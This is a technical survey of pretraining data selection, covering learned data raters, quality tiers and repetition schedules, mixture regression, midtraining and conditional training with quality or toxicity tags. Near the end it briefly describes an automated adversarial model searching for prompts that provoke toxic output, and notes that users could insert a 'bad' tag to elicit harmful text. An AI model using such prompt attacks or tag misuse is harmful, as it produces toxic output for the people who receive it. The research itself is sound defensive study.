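This is closely related to the formula for a single step. If a plain training step moves the parameters by −η times the weighted sum of the documents' gradients, raising one document's weight changes the held-out loss at a rate of −η · (g_target · g_doc), where g_target is the target's gradient after the step. The DataRater learns to predict from a document's text whether it should get more weight, so it can score documents it has never seen.

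The researchers trained one DataRater for each of three datasets, using eight language models with 400 million parameters each. The target was held-out text from the same dataset, so each DataRater was meant to help a language model learn that dataset faster. The best share of documents to discard was 75% for the Pile, 50% for a lightly filtered version of C4 and 10% for the standard C4.

For models with 1 billion parameters, filtering cut the computation needed to match the unfiltered baseline by up to 46.6%, after accounting for the computation used to score the documents. Filtering the Pile raised HellaSwag accuracy from 41.5% to 46.2%, but filtering the standard C4 raised it only from 50.3% to 50.8% and made the loss on Wikipedia slightly worse. The method mainly found obvious faults, such as garbled characters, scanning errors and long lists of numbers, and most of these had already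 been removed from C4, the cleaner dataset.

The 46.6% saving excludes the computation used to train the DataRater, which was 58.4% of the amount needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model. Even in the best case, the DataRater would reduce total computation only if its scores were used to train at least two models of that size. Training it would take little computation compared with training a much larger model, but the researchers did not test whether the scores still work for pretraining models above 1 billion parameters.

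### Testing a batch of text in a short run

A developer building a classifier mainly needs to know which examples to train it on, and that doesn't always require scoring documents individually. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests each candidate set of examples on a language model before building a classifier from it.

The test starts with a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. It trains the model on another 10 billion tokens, 30% from the candidate set and 70% from the usual mixture, and compares the benchmark results with those of a run on the usual mixture alone. This takes about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for testing the data by training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

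Starting from a nearly finished model also avoids a weakness of very short runs from scratch, which can rank datasets differently from longer runs. When Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch, FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens, but FineWeb was ahead after 380 billion. When they compared the same two datasets using the short check, the trends were similar to those in 100-billion-token runs. That is only one comparison, and the check measures how useful text is at the end of training, which may differ from how useful it is at the start.

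The examples that passed included textbooks, synthetic educational text, highly graded web pages, and the instructions and Reddit explanations used to train DCLM's classifier. A fastText classifier trained on them selected about 1 trillion English tokens from FineWeb. Retraining the classifier on its own selections helped the first time but not after that. Keeping only pages that several classifiers had selected improved the results consistently.

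### When documents affect one another

Most of the scores above assume that each document helps or harms training independently of the others. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026) argues that this assumption fails badly for synthetic data, where many texts resemble one another.

A small example shows how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose a model has two parameters whose best values are (0, 0) and whose current values are (2, 1), and the target loss is half the squared distance between the current and best values, or 2.5. Training on a batch changes the parameters by the average of the changes each document would cause on its own.

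| Training batch | New position | Target loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | (0, −2) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Document B | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Document C | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A and B | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Two copies of C | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Document C has by far the highest individual score, but A and B together make the best batch because their errors cancel. Choosing documents by individual score would select copies of C instead.

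To test this, Jiao and Xiong built groups of 5,120 rewritten web pages from RePro. The groups had nearly identical average scores for their individual pages, but some covered one subject and others up to 20. When they trained a model on each whole group, the effects on the target loss varied widely. They then trained a 400-million-parameter model further on groups chosen in three ways. Average accuracy on eight tests was 32.0% for groups chosen by their joint effect, 31.2% for those chosen by individual scores and 30.9% for random ones.

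Nearly all of the 0.8-point average advantage of choosing by group came from one reading test, SQuAD, where accuracy was 16.2%, compared with 10.3% using individual scores. With groups twice as large, the two methods tied on SQuAD and the average advantage fell to about 0.5 points. The experiment clearly shows that individual scores can miss differences between groups, but it is weaker evidence that choosing by group produces much better models.

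Measuring every group's effect takes a lot of compute, so the researchers looked for a way to predict where individual scores are most likely to mislead. The best predictor was how much the gradients within a group differ, because differing gradients can cancel, as they did for A and B. When the researchers fully measured only the fifth of groups with the most varied gradients, they found 75% of the groups that belonged in the top tenth, compared with 20% when they picked the fifth at random.

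### Reusable rules and automated searches

A ranking of documents is also specific to the model that produced it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that text may be worthless to a model that has already learned from it, so the most influential documents aren't necessarily the ones to train on next. They want researchers to find out why certain documents helped and turn the reasons into rules that work on new data.

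Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores had reflected common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. After correcting for this and penalising only about 2% of tokens during training, the researchers cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency.

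Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they say their case fails if rules found this way don't beat ordinary classifiers and perplexity filters on new corpora for the same total computation, including the computation used to find the rules. This is a fair standard, and DataRater's headline saving doesn't meet it.

In *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), AI agents search for the rules by writing programs that select documents by features such as length, variety of wording, topic and perplexity. The system trains small models (125 million parameters) on a sample of each program's selection and reports the result to the agent, which revises the program. Agents built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,200 programs, half to reduce the loss on held-out text and half to raise a benchmark average similar to DCLM's core score.

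The best program for reducing loss picks a third of the documents at random. It chooses the rest by comparing documents three at a time and usually taking the highest-scoring one. Predictable text scores well only if its wording is also varied, which stops the program from favouring repetitive boilerplate.

The gains were tiny. At 125 million parameters, the loss fell from 0.9484 bits per byte with random selection to 0.9475, but at 1.3 billion it was slightly higher than with random selection (0.7065 against 0.7055). The program found by optimising benchmarks scored 27.3 at the largest size, compared with 26.1 for random selection, but the difference wasn't statistically significant over three runs. The DCLM classifier did worse than random selection on the same corpus, NVIDIA's ClimbMix. ClimbMix is already heavily curated, so further selection may have had little left to improve, as with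 perplexity correlations.

### The choice of target

The main objection to all these methods is that they optimise for whatever target the developer picks. Calian and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may not suit other tasks and could amplify any bias in the target. The Pile, for example, is over 97% English, and its DataRater gave low scores to text in other languages. A DataRater strongly favoured forums, Quora and podcasts when they used human conversations as the target for choosing later training data. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* warns that relying too much on influence can also reduce variety.

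Defenders of this approach can reply that every quality score has a target, and that this approach makes the target explicit. DCLM's developers, for example, chose their reference set for its benchmark results, and FineWeb-Edu's rubric favours school subjects. Calian and colleagues see an advantage in letting developers specify what they want from the finished model without having to guess which text will produce it.

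Yu and colleagues tested how much the target matters by replacing LAMBADA with school science questions in two formats, or with FLAN, a broad collection of instructions. Average accuracy stayed between 45.5% and 46.0%, but results on individual tests varied more. With FLAN, accuracy on the science questions rose from 42.2% to 45.1%, while accuracy on a test of yes-or-no questions fell from 59.1% to 56.2%. The stable averages are reassuring, but they changed the target only for a short final stage of training, so changing it for a whole run could affect results more.

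The objection is therefore a reason to use a broad target and to test the model on tasks that weren't used to select the data. Switching to a classifier or a judge wouldn't avoid the problem, because each also has a target, though one that is harder to see. Cost is a bigger obstacle, and so is the lack of evidence at scale, since the largest model pretrained on selected data in these studies had 3 billion parameters.

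It is unclear whether frontier developers use such scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their filters for outsiders to tell. DataRater's developers at Google DeepMind thank the Gemini data team, but they call it a "first proof of concept" and don't report using it for Gemini. Reflection's quality scores for Beam come from a judge's labels instead. The short training run is the method with the clearest link to a large developer, since Wang and colleagues credit it to Meta's work on Llama 3.1.

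## Turning scores into a training mixture

Developers can turn the same scores into very different training sets, because a ranking of documents doesn't determine how often a model should see each one.

The simplest way to use a score is to keep only the pages above a threshold, as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM do. This gives a page just above the threshold the same weight as the best page in the corpus and discards pages that score only slightly lower.

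Developers can also sort documents into quality tiers and treat each tier differently, for example by rewriting the pages in the worst one. They can also give each tier a repetition rate, which is the average number of times its documents appear in training. A rate of 2 means every document appears twice, 0.5 means half of them appear once, and 0 means none appear.

Suppose a corpus has ten equal tiers and the developer has room for six tiers' worth of text. With a cut-off, the developer can train on the top six tiers once or the top three twice. With separate repetition rates, the developer can also train on the best tier three times, the second-best twice and the third-best once.

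### Olmo 3's upsampling curves

The Allen Institute used quality scores to set how often web text was repeated in training its open model Olmo 3. It had 8.14 trillion tokens of web text and trained on 4.51 trillion, counting repeats. It removed duplicates aggressively beforehand so that the model would see a page more than once only if the page's score was high enough.

The institute sorted the pages into WebOrganizer's 24 topics and then split each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, making 480 groups. Ranking pages within each topic keeps the score from changing the mix of topics, whereas a single cut-off for the whole web changes it. Wettig and colleagues traced most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit to this kind of change in the topic mix.

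Each topic has a curve that gives the repetition rate at every level of quality. If x is a page's rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the rate is

f(x) = C · (x − a)^p · e^(λ(x − a)) for x ≥ a, and 0 for x < a

The institute set a to 0.4, which deletes the worst 40% of every topic. A program then looks for values of C, p and λ that satisfy two conditions. The area under the curve must equal the number of tokens wanted from the topic divided by the number available, and the top 5% of the text must not repeat more than seven times on average. If the developer wants 60 billion tokens from a topic that has 100 billion, the area must be 0.6. The top 5% of that topic is 5 billion tokens, so at the maximum rate it would supply 35 billion of the 60 billion.

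To test the method, the institute trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table shows their loss on three groups of tests, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Selection | Repeats | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
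| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Upsampling curve | Varies | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The curve beat every cut-off on all three groups, and for mathematics and code its lead was much larger than the differences between cut-offs. Part of the lead may come from the set-up, because the description in *Olmo 3* suggests that only the cut-off runs reproduced the amount of repetition in the full-size run.

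### Beam's English web text

Reflection adapted this method for Beam. It used its own classifier to sort the English web text into twenty tiers with equal numbers of tokens, then tested how many tiers to keep and how often to repeat each one.

In the first experiment, Reflection kept only the best few tiers and repeated each the same number of times. Keeping fewer tiers meant repeating each one more, because the amount of training stayed the same. With the final run's proportions, for example, the model would go through three tiers 4.5 times, six tiers 2.25 times or nine tiers 1.5 times.

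The best number of tiers to keep rose from three for the smallest models tested to six for the largest. Beam would be larger than any of these and train for much longer, so Reflection kept nine tiers, or 45% of the tokens. Nine is an extrapolation, since it wasn't the best setting at any size tested. The trend supports keeping more than six tiers but doesn't show whether eight or twelve would have been better than nine.

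Reflection then kept the nine tiers fixed and varied their repetition rates. The best schedule was an exponential taper with a maximum rate of about 2 and an average of about 1.5. It was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than repeating all nine tiers equally.

A simple taper with these properties starts at 2 and multiplies the rate by 0.926 for each step down in quality:

rate of tier k = 2 · 0.926^(k − 1)

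The table works this out for the nine tiers. These rates are an illustration that fits the published figures, not Reflection's actual settings.

| Tier | Repetition rate | Share of English web tokens in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 2.00 | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.85 | 13.7% |
| 3 | 1.71 | 12.7% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 11.8% |
| 5 | 1.47 | 10.9% |
| 6 | 1.36 | 10.1% |
| 7 | 1.26 | 9.3% |
| 8 | 1.17 | 8.7% |
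| 9 | 1.08 | 8.0% |

The repetition rates add up to 13.5, an average of 1.5 across the nine tiers. Equal repetition would give each tier 11.1% of the tokens, so even the best tier gains less than four percentage points. A 10% saving is good for such a small change, though Reflection gained more by replacing DCLM's classifier with its own.

Beam's schedule is much flatter than Olmo 3's, which allows up to seven repeats. The two developers used different classifiers, and Reflection tested larger models, which did better with a broader selection. The amount of text available doesn't explain the difference, because both developers trained on fewer tokens than they had ranked (about 0.55 training tokens per ranked token for Olmo 3 and 0.7 for Beam).

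### Nemotron-CC and the supply of unique text

NVIDIA built Nemotron-CC for long training runs, which need a lot of unique text. Su and colleagues estimate that removing near-copies across each whole dataset leaves only 1 trillion of the 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM's dataset and 0.2 trillion tokens in FineWeb-Edu.

NVIDIA first looked for good pages that a single classifier would miss. In one Common Crawl snapshot, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers agreed on only 10% of the pages that at least one of them rated as high quality. NVIDIA therefore used three classifiers, DCLM's and two of its own, to rank every page. Each classifier ranked pages from 0 to 19, with about 5% of pages at each rank, and each page kept its highest rank. A page with ranks of 4, 7 and 19 would go into the top group.

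In a test on 13 snapshots, the combination rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each of its three classifiers alone. A model trained on that text averaged 59.4% on nine tests, while models trained on the individual classifiers' selections averaged 58.0% to 58.4%. That lead depends on Social IQA, a three-choice test on which two of the other models scored about 34%, close to guessing. Without that test, the model trained on the DCLM classifier's selection leads 61.5% to 61.1%. Combining the classifiers therefore selected far more text, probably of about the same value.

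NVIDIA next checked whether the 20 groups differed in usefulness. For each group, it took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from that group. It then used the results to merge the groups into five tiers.

| Tier | Original groups | Billions of tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 13% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 12% |
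| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20% |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9% |

The low tier is small because all three classifiers have to rank a page near the bottom for it to end up there.

NVIDIA applies heuristic filters only to lower-quality pages, because the filters had been deleting 18% of the high-quality tokens. It also uses a 12-billion-parameter language model to rewrite low-tier pages in the style of Wikipedia and to turn high-quality pages into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. This produced 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, most of them from high-quality pages.

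Rewriting the low-quality pages raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 54.0% but lowered MMLU from 48.2% to 47.1%. Su and colleagues suspect the rewriting introduced false information but didn't check the new text for accuracy. For high-quality pages, replacing four of eight repeats with synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8% to 56.7%. The Allen Institute later tested several kinds of NVIDIA's synthetic text for the end of Olmo 3's training and used only the questions and answers, because the others did worse than ordinary web pages.

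The next table compares models with 8 billion parameters after 1 trillion training tokens, 73% of which came from the dataset named.

| Web dataset | Unique real tokens | Synthetic tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | None | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| DCLM | 1.0 trillion | None | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, all tiers | 4.4 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 53.0% | 57.8% |
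| Nemotron-CC, best text only | 0.6 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 59.0% | 60.1% |

For a training run of this length, using only the highest-quality text gives clearly better results. The run needed 730 billion tokens of web text, and Nemotron-CC has 1.1 trillion tokens of that quality, so the model didn't have to train on any of it twice.

NVIDIA also trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 7.2 trillion came from a weighted version of the full dataset. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. However, Llama scored higher on six of the ten tests, and the averages were close, at 64.7% for NVIDIA's model and 64.2% for Llama.

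The 15-trillion-token run shows that the full dataset can support long training, but not that it beats a smaller, purer dataset over the same number of tokens. Testing that would take a second run that repeats the best text about six and a half times. The outcome isn't obvious, because Fang and colleagues found that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text can work well.

### Searching for a mixture

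Developers also have to decide what share of the training text should come from each source and topic. OpenAI set these shares by hand for GPT-3, with filtered web pages making up 60% of the training tokens and Wikipedia 3%.

*DoReMi* replaced this judgement with a small model of 280 million parameters. As the small model trains, an algorithm gives more weight to the sources on which it performs worst relative to a reference model. The final weights set the mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters. In tests, this worked better than equal shares or shares set by people.

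Many later methods follow *RegMix* (2025), which trains hundreds of models with 1 million parameters, each on a random mixture. It then fits a regression that predicts a model's loss from the share of each kind of data in its mixture. The developer can use the regression to score any number of new mixtures without training more models, and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss.

A formula that predicts a model's performance from each source's share of the training mixture needs to be nonlinear or to have limits on those shares. If each extra percentage point of a source always had the same effect, the mixture with the best predicted performance would contain only one source.

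For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute trained about five small models for every source or topic in the search, each with 30 million parameters and 3 billion training tokens. It fitted a separate regression to predict the result on each test, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average that didn't repeat any source more than about four to seven times. The FineMath dataset has 34 billion tokens, so a limit of seven repeats would cap its share of a 6-trillion-token run at 4%. Its final share was 2.6%, or about 4.5 repeats. The Olmo 3 mixture includes its code about three times but only two thirds of its Wikipedia text.

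The sources kept changing while the institute worked on the mixture. To avoid starting again each time, it froze the shares it had already found, treated that mixture as a single source and searched only over the new sources.

The optimised web mixture had much more science and software than the web does. In models with 1 billion parameters, it lowered the loss by an average of 0.056 bits per byte over 54 tests, though 13 of them got slightly worse. The institute also searched for mixtures aimed at one kind of test:

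| Mixture | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Aimed at general questions | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Aimed at mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Aimed at code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Final mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

The institute attributes the final mixture's slightly higher losses to balancing several goals. But the mathematics mixture beat it on general questions and mathematics and was only slightly worse on code. Limits on repetition may partly explain this, or the small models' results may not have predicted the larger models' results well enough.

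Researchers don't agree on which formula to fit. The speaker in a talk published by Snorkel AI notes that researchers recommend a different regression for each method and report that each one fits well.

### Marin's 200 buckets

The open Marin project combines topics, quality scores and regression in one search. Held describes Marin's data pipeline, Datakit, which started with 152 open datasets containing 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the text came from a few large collections, and the rest came from many small ones, such as books, competition problems and vector drawings.

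Many of these datasets draw on the same web crawls, and removing duplicates across all the datasets deleted 2.13 trillion tokens. Datakit also deletes any document that shares a run of 13 words with a benchmark, which removed another 14 billion tokens and left about 23.1 trillion.

Datakit uses an embedding model to sort the documents into 40 topics without predefined categories. NVIDIA's *CLIMB* had used a similar method, which grouped documents by meaning and then used a small model to search for the best mixture of the groups. Datakit also assigns each document to one of five quality bands, with different thresholds for prose, code and mathematics so that code isn't judged by the standard for essays. The 40 topics and five bands make 200 buckets.

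Marin then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the 200 buckets, about five per bucket, as the Allen Institute had done. A regression on the results predicts benchmark scores from the bucket weights, and Marin used it to choose the final weights.

This search can find a different way to weight quality bands for each topic. Olmo 3's curves always delete the bottom 40% and rise with quality. Marin's regression could give a low-quality band of cooking pages more weight than a high-quality band of legal pages, or give a topic's middle band more weight than its top one. Held argues that lower-quality text can be worth including because much of what a model encounters in use is messy.

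The drawback is that the regression must learn 200 weights from about 1,000 noisy results. It also depends on small models responding to a mixture in the same way as large ones, and the target model is very large. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, to be trained on 18 trillion tokens. That is less than the text Marin had left, so the weights determine what to leave out as well as what to repeat.

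The mixture also changed during pretraining, which finished on 5 November 2026. The loss curve in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), published four days later, marks an update to the mixture and then a second phase.

### Saving good text for the end

Developers often hold back some of their best text for midtraining, a shorter stage after the main run. One reason is that small datasets would have little effect in the main run. Olmo 3's midtraining includes a mathematics dataset of 10.7 billion tokens, which is 11% of the 100 billion tokens in that stage but would be only 0.2% of the 6 trillion in the main run.

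Another reason is that the learning rate falls steadily to zero during Olmo 3's midtraining. The model has a good chance of retaining what it learns at this point, because there is little later training to overwrite it.

The institute had a third reason for holding back questions with answers and example conversations. This data affects benchmark scores so strongly that it would have made the effects of other sources hard to measure during the main run.

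The institute chose text for this stage using short training runs similar to those used for Ultra-FineWeb. It typically trained a nearly finished model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. The 10.7-billion-token mathematics dataset raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, by 38.2 points.

Some of these gains probably come from training on text that resembles the benchmark. One successful dataset, TinyMATH, contains 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 training problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH. Adding it raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. The short runs don't compare using this text late with using it early, so they can't show that the end of training is the best time for it.

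Midtraining still includes ordinary text so that the model doesn't forget what it has learned. High-quality web pages make up 22.5% of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens. Beam's first midtraining stage used 850 billion tokens, of which 90% were new material and 10% were good text from pretraining.

### Whether selection matters less for large models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much improvements in data have contributed to pretraining progress since 2019. They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year, trained small models with different combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

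For models trained with 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations each, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold. The change in recipes, which include the model's design and optimiser, improved it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The 12.0 figure mainly measures purity. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train on only about 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 dataset, a copy of GPT-2's WebText, had about 9 billion, so a model that size wouldn't run out of text. The benchmarks also favour the 2025 dataset, Ultra-FineWeb, because its developers chose their classifier's training examples by how much those examples raised benchmark scores.

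Patel and Han themselves doubt that the result holds for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can train on it and still learn from the rest. Large models also train on so many tokens that a strict filter would force them to repeat the same text dozens of times. Many improvements to models make larger runs possible rather than saving computation at a given size, and an experiment with small models can't measure that benefit. Beam's pretraining took about 330,000 times as much computation as the models in this experiment.

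Reflection's finding that larger models did better with more tiers is consistent with this. Reflection kept the number of passes about the same at every size, so more repetition at larger sizes can't explain the result. Larger models may learn more from mediocre text, or they may memorise repeated text sooner.

Estimates of how much repetition is safe vary widely. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes. The Allen Institute allows seven for its best web text, while Reflection's best schedule used at most about two. The limit probably depends on what other data is available, since a fifth pass over an excellent page may help more than a first pass over spam but less than a first pass over a decent page.

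Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text eventually beats filtered text, but the training required grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. They estimate that the full crawl would require 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite and ten times one forecast for 2030.

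Even that estimate comes from a comparison with simple rules that delete text outright. Mohri and colleagues didn't test schedules that keep weak pages but show them less often. If larger models benefit from more of the web, developers can add tiers and narrow the gap between how often they show strong and weak pages, while still showing the strong ones more often.

### A higher final level, or the same level sooner

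When a filter improves a model's performance after a fixed amount of training, it may have raised the model's final level, or it may only have helped the model reach the same level with less data. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first effect "advancement" and the second "acceleration". An advantage from acceleration shrinks as training continues, because the model trained on uncurated data catches up.

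They argue that curation can improve a model only if the uncurated training data differs from the target, meaning the text or tasks the developer cares about. Let L(θ) be the expected loss on the target for a model with parameters θ. If the uncurated data has the same distribution as the target, training on it minimises L directly. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model reaches the lowest value of L that its design allows. Training on curated data gives some other parameters θ′, and L(θ′) can't be lower than that minimum.

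To see whether there is a gap, the researchers train one model on uncurated data and compare its loss on the target with its loss on the training text. Some text is harder to predict for any model, so they subtract the same difference for a reference model. In the simplest case, the result is

Δ = |(target loss − training loss) − (reference model's target loss − reference model's training loss)|

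For example, if the trained model's loss is 1.90 on the target and 1.70 on its training text, the difference is 0.20. If the reference model's losses are 2.50 and 2.45, its difference is 0.05, so Δ is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

The experiment used models with 160 million parameters and text from seven sources. It compared equal shares of each source with five ways of optimising the mixture. The table shows perplexity on the target, where lower is better.

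| Target | Δ | Equal shares | RegMix | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same seven sources, equally weighted | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.80 | 19.66 |
| The same, with only 300 million tokens to train on | 0.649 | 28.60 | 28.24 | 26.02 |
| A source left out of training | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.63 | 40.17 |

When the training data matched the target, no method clearly beat equal shares. RegMix led by 3.5 points partway through, but that lead disappeared. When a source was missing or text was scarce, the gains lasted to the end of the longest runs. The pattern was the same with 1.1 billion parameters, though runs of this size can't show what would happen with unlimited training. Δ is also a poor guide to how gains compare across settings, since the setting with the highest Δ gained much less than the one with the missing source.

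There is usually a gap between raw web text, which is full of menus and adverts, and the answers and working code that users want. Good text is also scarce, and repeating a small source too often creates another gap because the model starts to memorise it. Curation can therefore improve the model's final performance in principle, but Wang and colleagues stress that a gap doesn't guarantee an improvement.

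Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that adding adverts to the training data does little harm to a large enough model, even if no user ever asks for an advert. In a small model, learning to predict adverts comes at the expense of learning to predict physics, but a large enough model can learn both because the surrounding text shows which kind of page it is. The researchers expect lasting damage mainly from text that teaches wrong answers in contexts where the model should give correct ones, such as many pages stating that Copenhagen is the capital of France. They found few such pages when they searched Common Crawl for text related to exam questions.

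## Showing the model source and quality labels during training

In conditional training, developers put a label in front of each training text, so that the model doesn't have to infer what kind of page the text comes from. The label can be a quality score, a reward model's rating or the website's address. The model learns how texts with different labels differ, and the developer later requests the better kind by putting its label in front of the prompt. This lets developers keep text they would otherwise delete.

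### Tagging sentences as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a tag in front of nearly every sentence. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to maximise the log-probability of a document's sentences, x₁ to xₙ:

log P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

With a tag c in front of each sentence, it maximises

log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

The tag is "good" if the sentence's score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. For offensive language, the score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the sentence was offensive, and the threshold was strict, at about 0.06%. Two sentences from a hotel review might look like this, with invented scores:

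| Tag | Sentence | Probability of being offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The room was clean and quiet. | 0.02% |
| Bad | The manager is a complete idiot. | 97% |

The model trains on both sentences, so it can still learn from the second one that hotels have managers. To generate text, the developer puts the good tag at the start and sets the probability of any further tags to zero.

The tag helps because an ordinary model has to work out what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express this as

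P(word | text) = Σ P(word | text, label) · P(label | text)

where the sum is over the possible labels. Suppose the next word is an insult 20% of the time in bad sentences and 1% of the time in good ones. If the text so far suggests a 10% chance that the sentence is bad, the probability of an insult is 0.1 · 20% + 0.9 · 1%, or 2.9%. A hostile prompt might raise the chance of a bad sentence to 60%, and the probability of an insult to 12.4%. With the good tag in place, it stays at 1%. Real models are less tidy, because a hostile prompt can also make insults more likely in sentences tagged as good.

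### Six ways to train on the same scores

Korbak and colleagues scored text for three properties. The classifier Detoxify estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. Another program counted instances of personal data, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. A third checked each line of Python code for violations of PEP 8, the language's official style guide. Software produced all the scores, though people had labelled the comments used to train Detoxify.

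For each property, the researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, taken from the Pile or from public Python files. They compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives:

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | The same as other text |
| Filtering | Delete documents with a low average score and repeat the rest |
| Conditional training | Keep it and tag it as bad |
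| Unlikelihood training | Make its tokens less probable |
| Reward-weighted regression | Give each segment a weight of e^(R/β), where R is its score and β a setting |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weight tokens by how far the score exceeds the model's own estimate of it |

The researchers then generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. Filtering came first or second on all three properties and beat conditional training on code style. The two regression methods improved the scores only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable.

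The researchers measured lost capability by how far each model's predictions were from GPT-3's, or from a larger code model's for Python. Conditional training gave the best trade-off between toxicity and capability. For the other two properties, no other method beat it on both the property and capability. It was slightly better than ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage and roughly matched it on language tasks after further training. However, its model solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one, and its samples were less varied.

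Tagging the data from the start of training worked better than adding tags later. For the comparison, the researchers took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the data and used the scores to tag only the remainder. On personal data, where lower is better, conditional training throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when only the last half was tagged and 0.0023 when only the last tenth was.

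Another language model also searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. Models trained with tags resisted much better than ordinary ones, but their scores were still getting worse after ten rounds of attack. Models trained with unlikelihood training resisted best on toxicity and worst on personal data.

The scores probably overstate the performance of all the methods that use them, because the programs that labelled the training text also graded the output. A model could have learned to write insults that Detoxify misses. The models were also tiny by current standards.

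### Why tagging beat filtering

Filtering discards the whole of a rejected document, including its harmless sentences and any useful facts, whereas conditional training uses all the text. With filtering, the model then has to train repeatedly on the text that remains. This difference probably explains why filtering moved the model furthest from GPT-3 on personal data and code, although the filtered model did well on the programming problems.

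The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the filter kept or removed whole documents based on their average score, while the tags applied to single sentences. A bad sentence could therefore survive the filter in an otherwise good document. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging smaller segments worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. Some of tagging's advantage over filtering may therefore come from working on smaller segments, and a filter that removed single sentences might have done better.

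Conditional training also leaves the model able to produce the bad text, since it learns what follows both the bad tag and the good one. That may be acceptable for rude language if only the developer controls the tag. The protection is weaker if users can download the model and insert any tag they like.

### Quality tags on larger models

Google soon used the method in PaLM 2, its 2023 model. According to Korbak and colleagues, who cite the PaLM 2 report, tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data gave good results on toxicity.

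*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes using quality labels to make models more capable. A judge model with 30 billion parameters graded documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, then condensed the grades into one of five labels, from "low" to "high". The researchers put this label in front of the document. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, labelling only a subset of the mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7% on eight tests, compared with 43.1% without labels. Most of the gain was in mathematics and programming, while accuracy on one set of science questions fell by two points.

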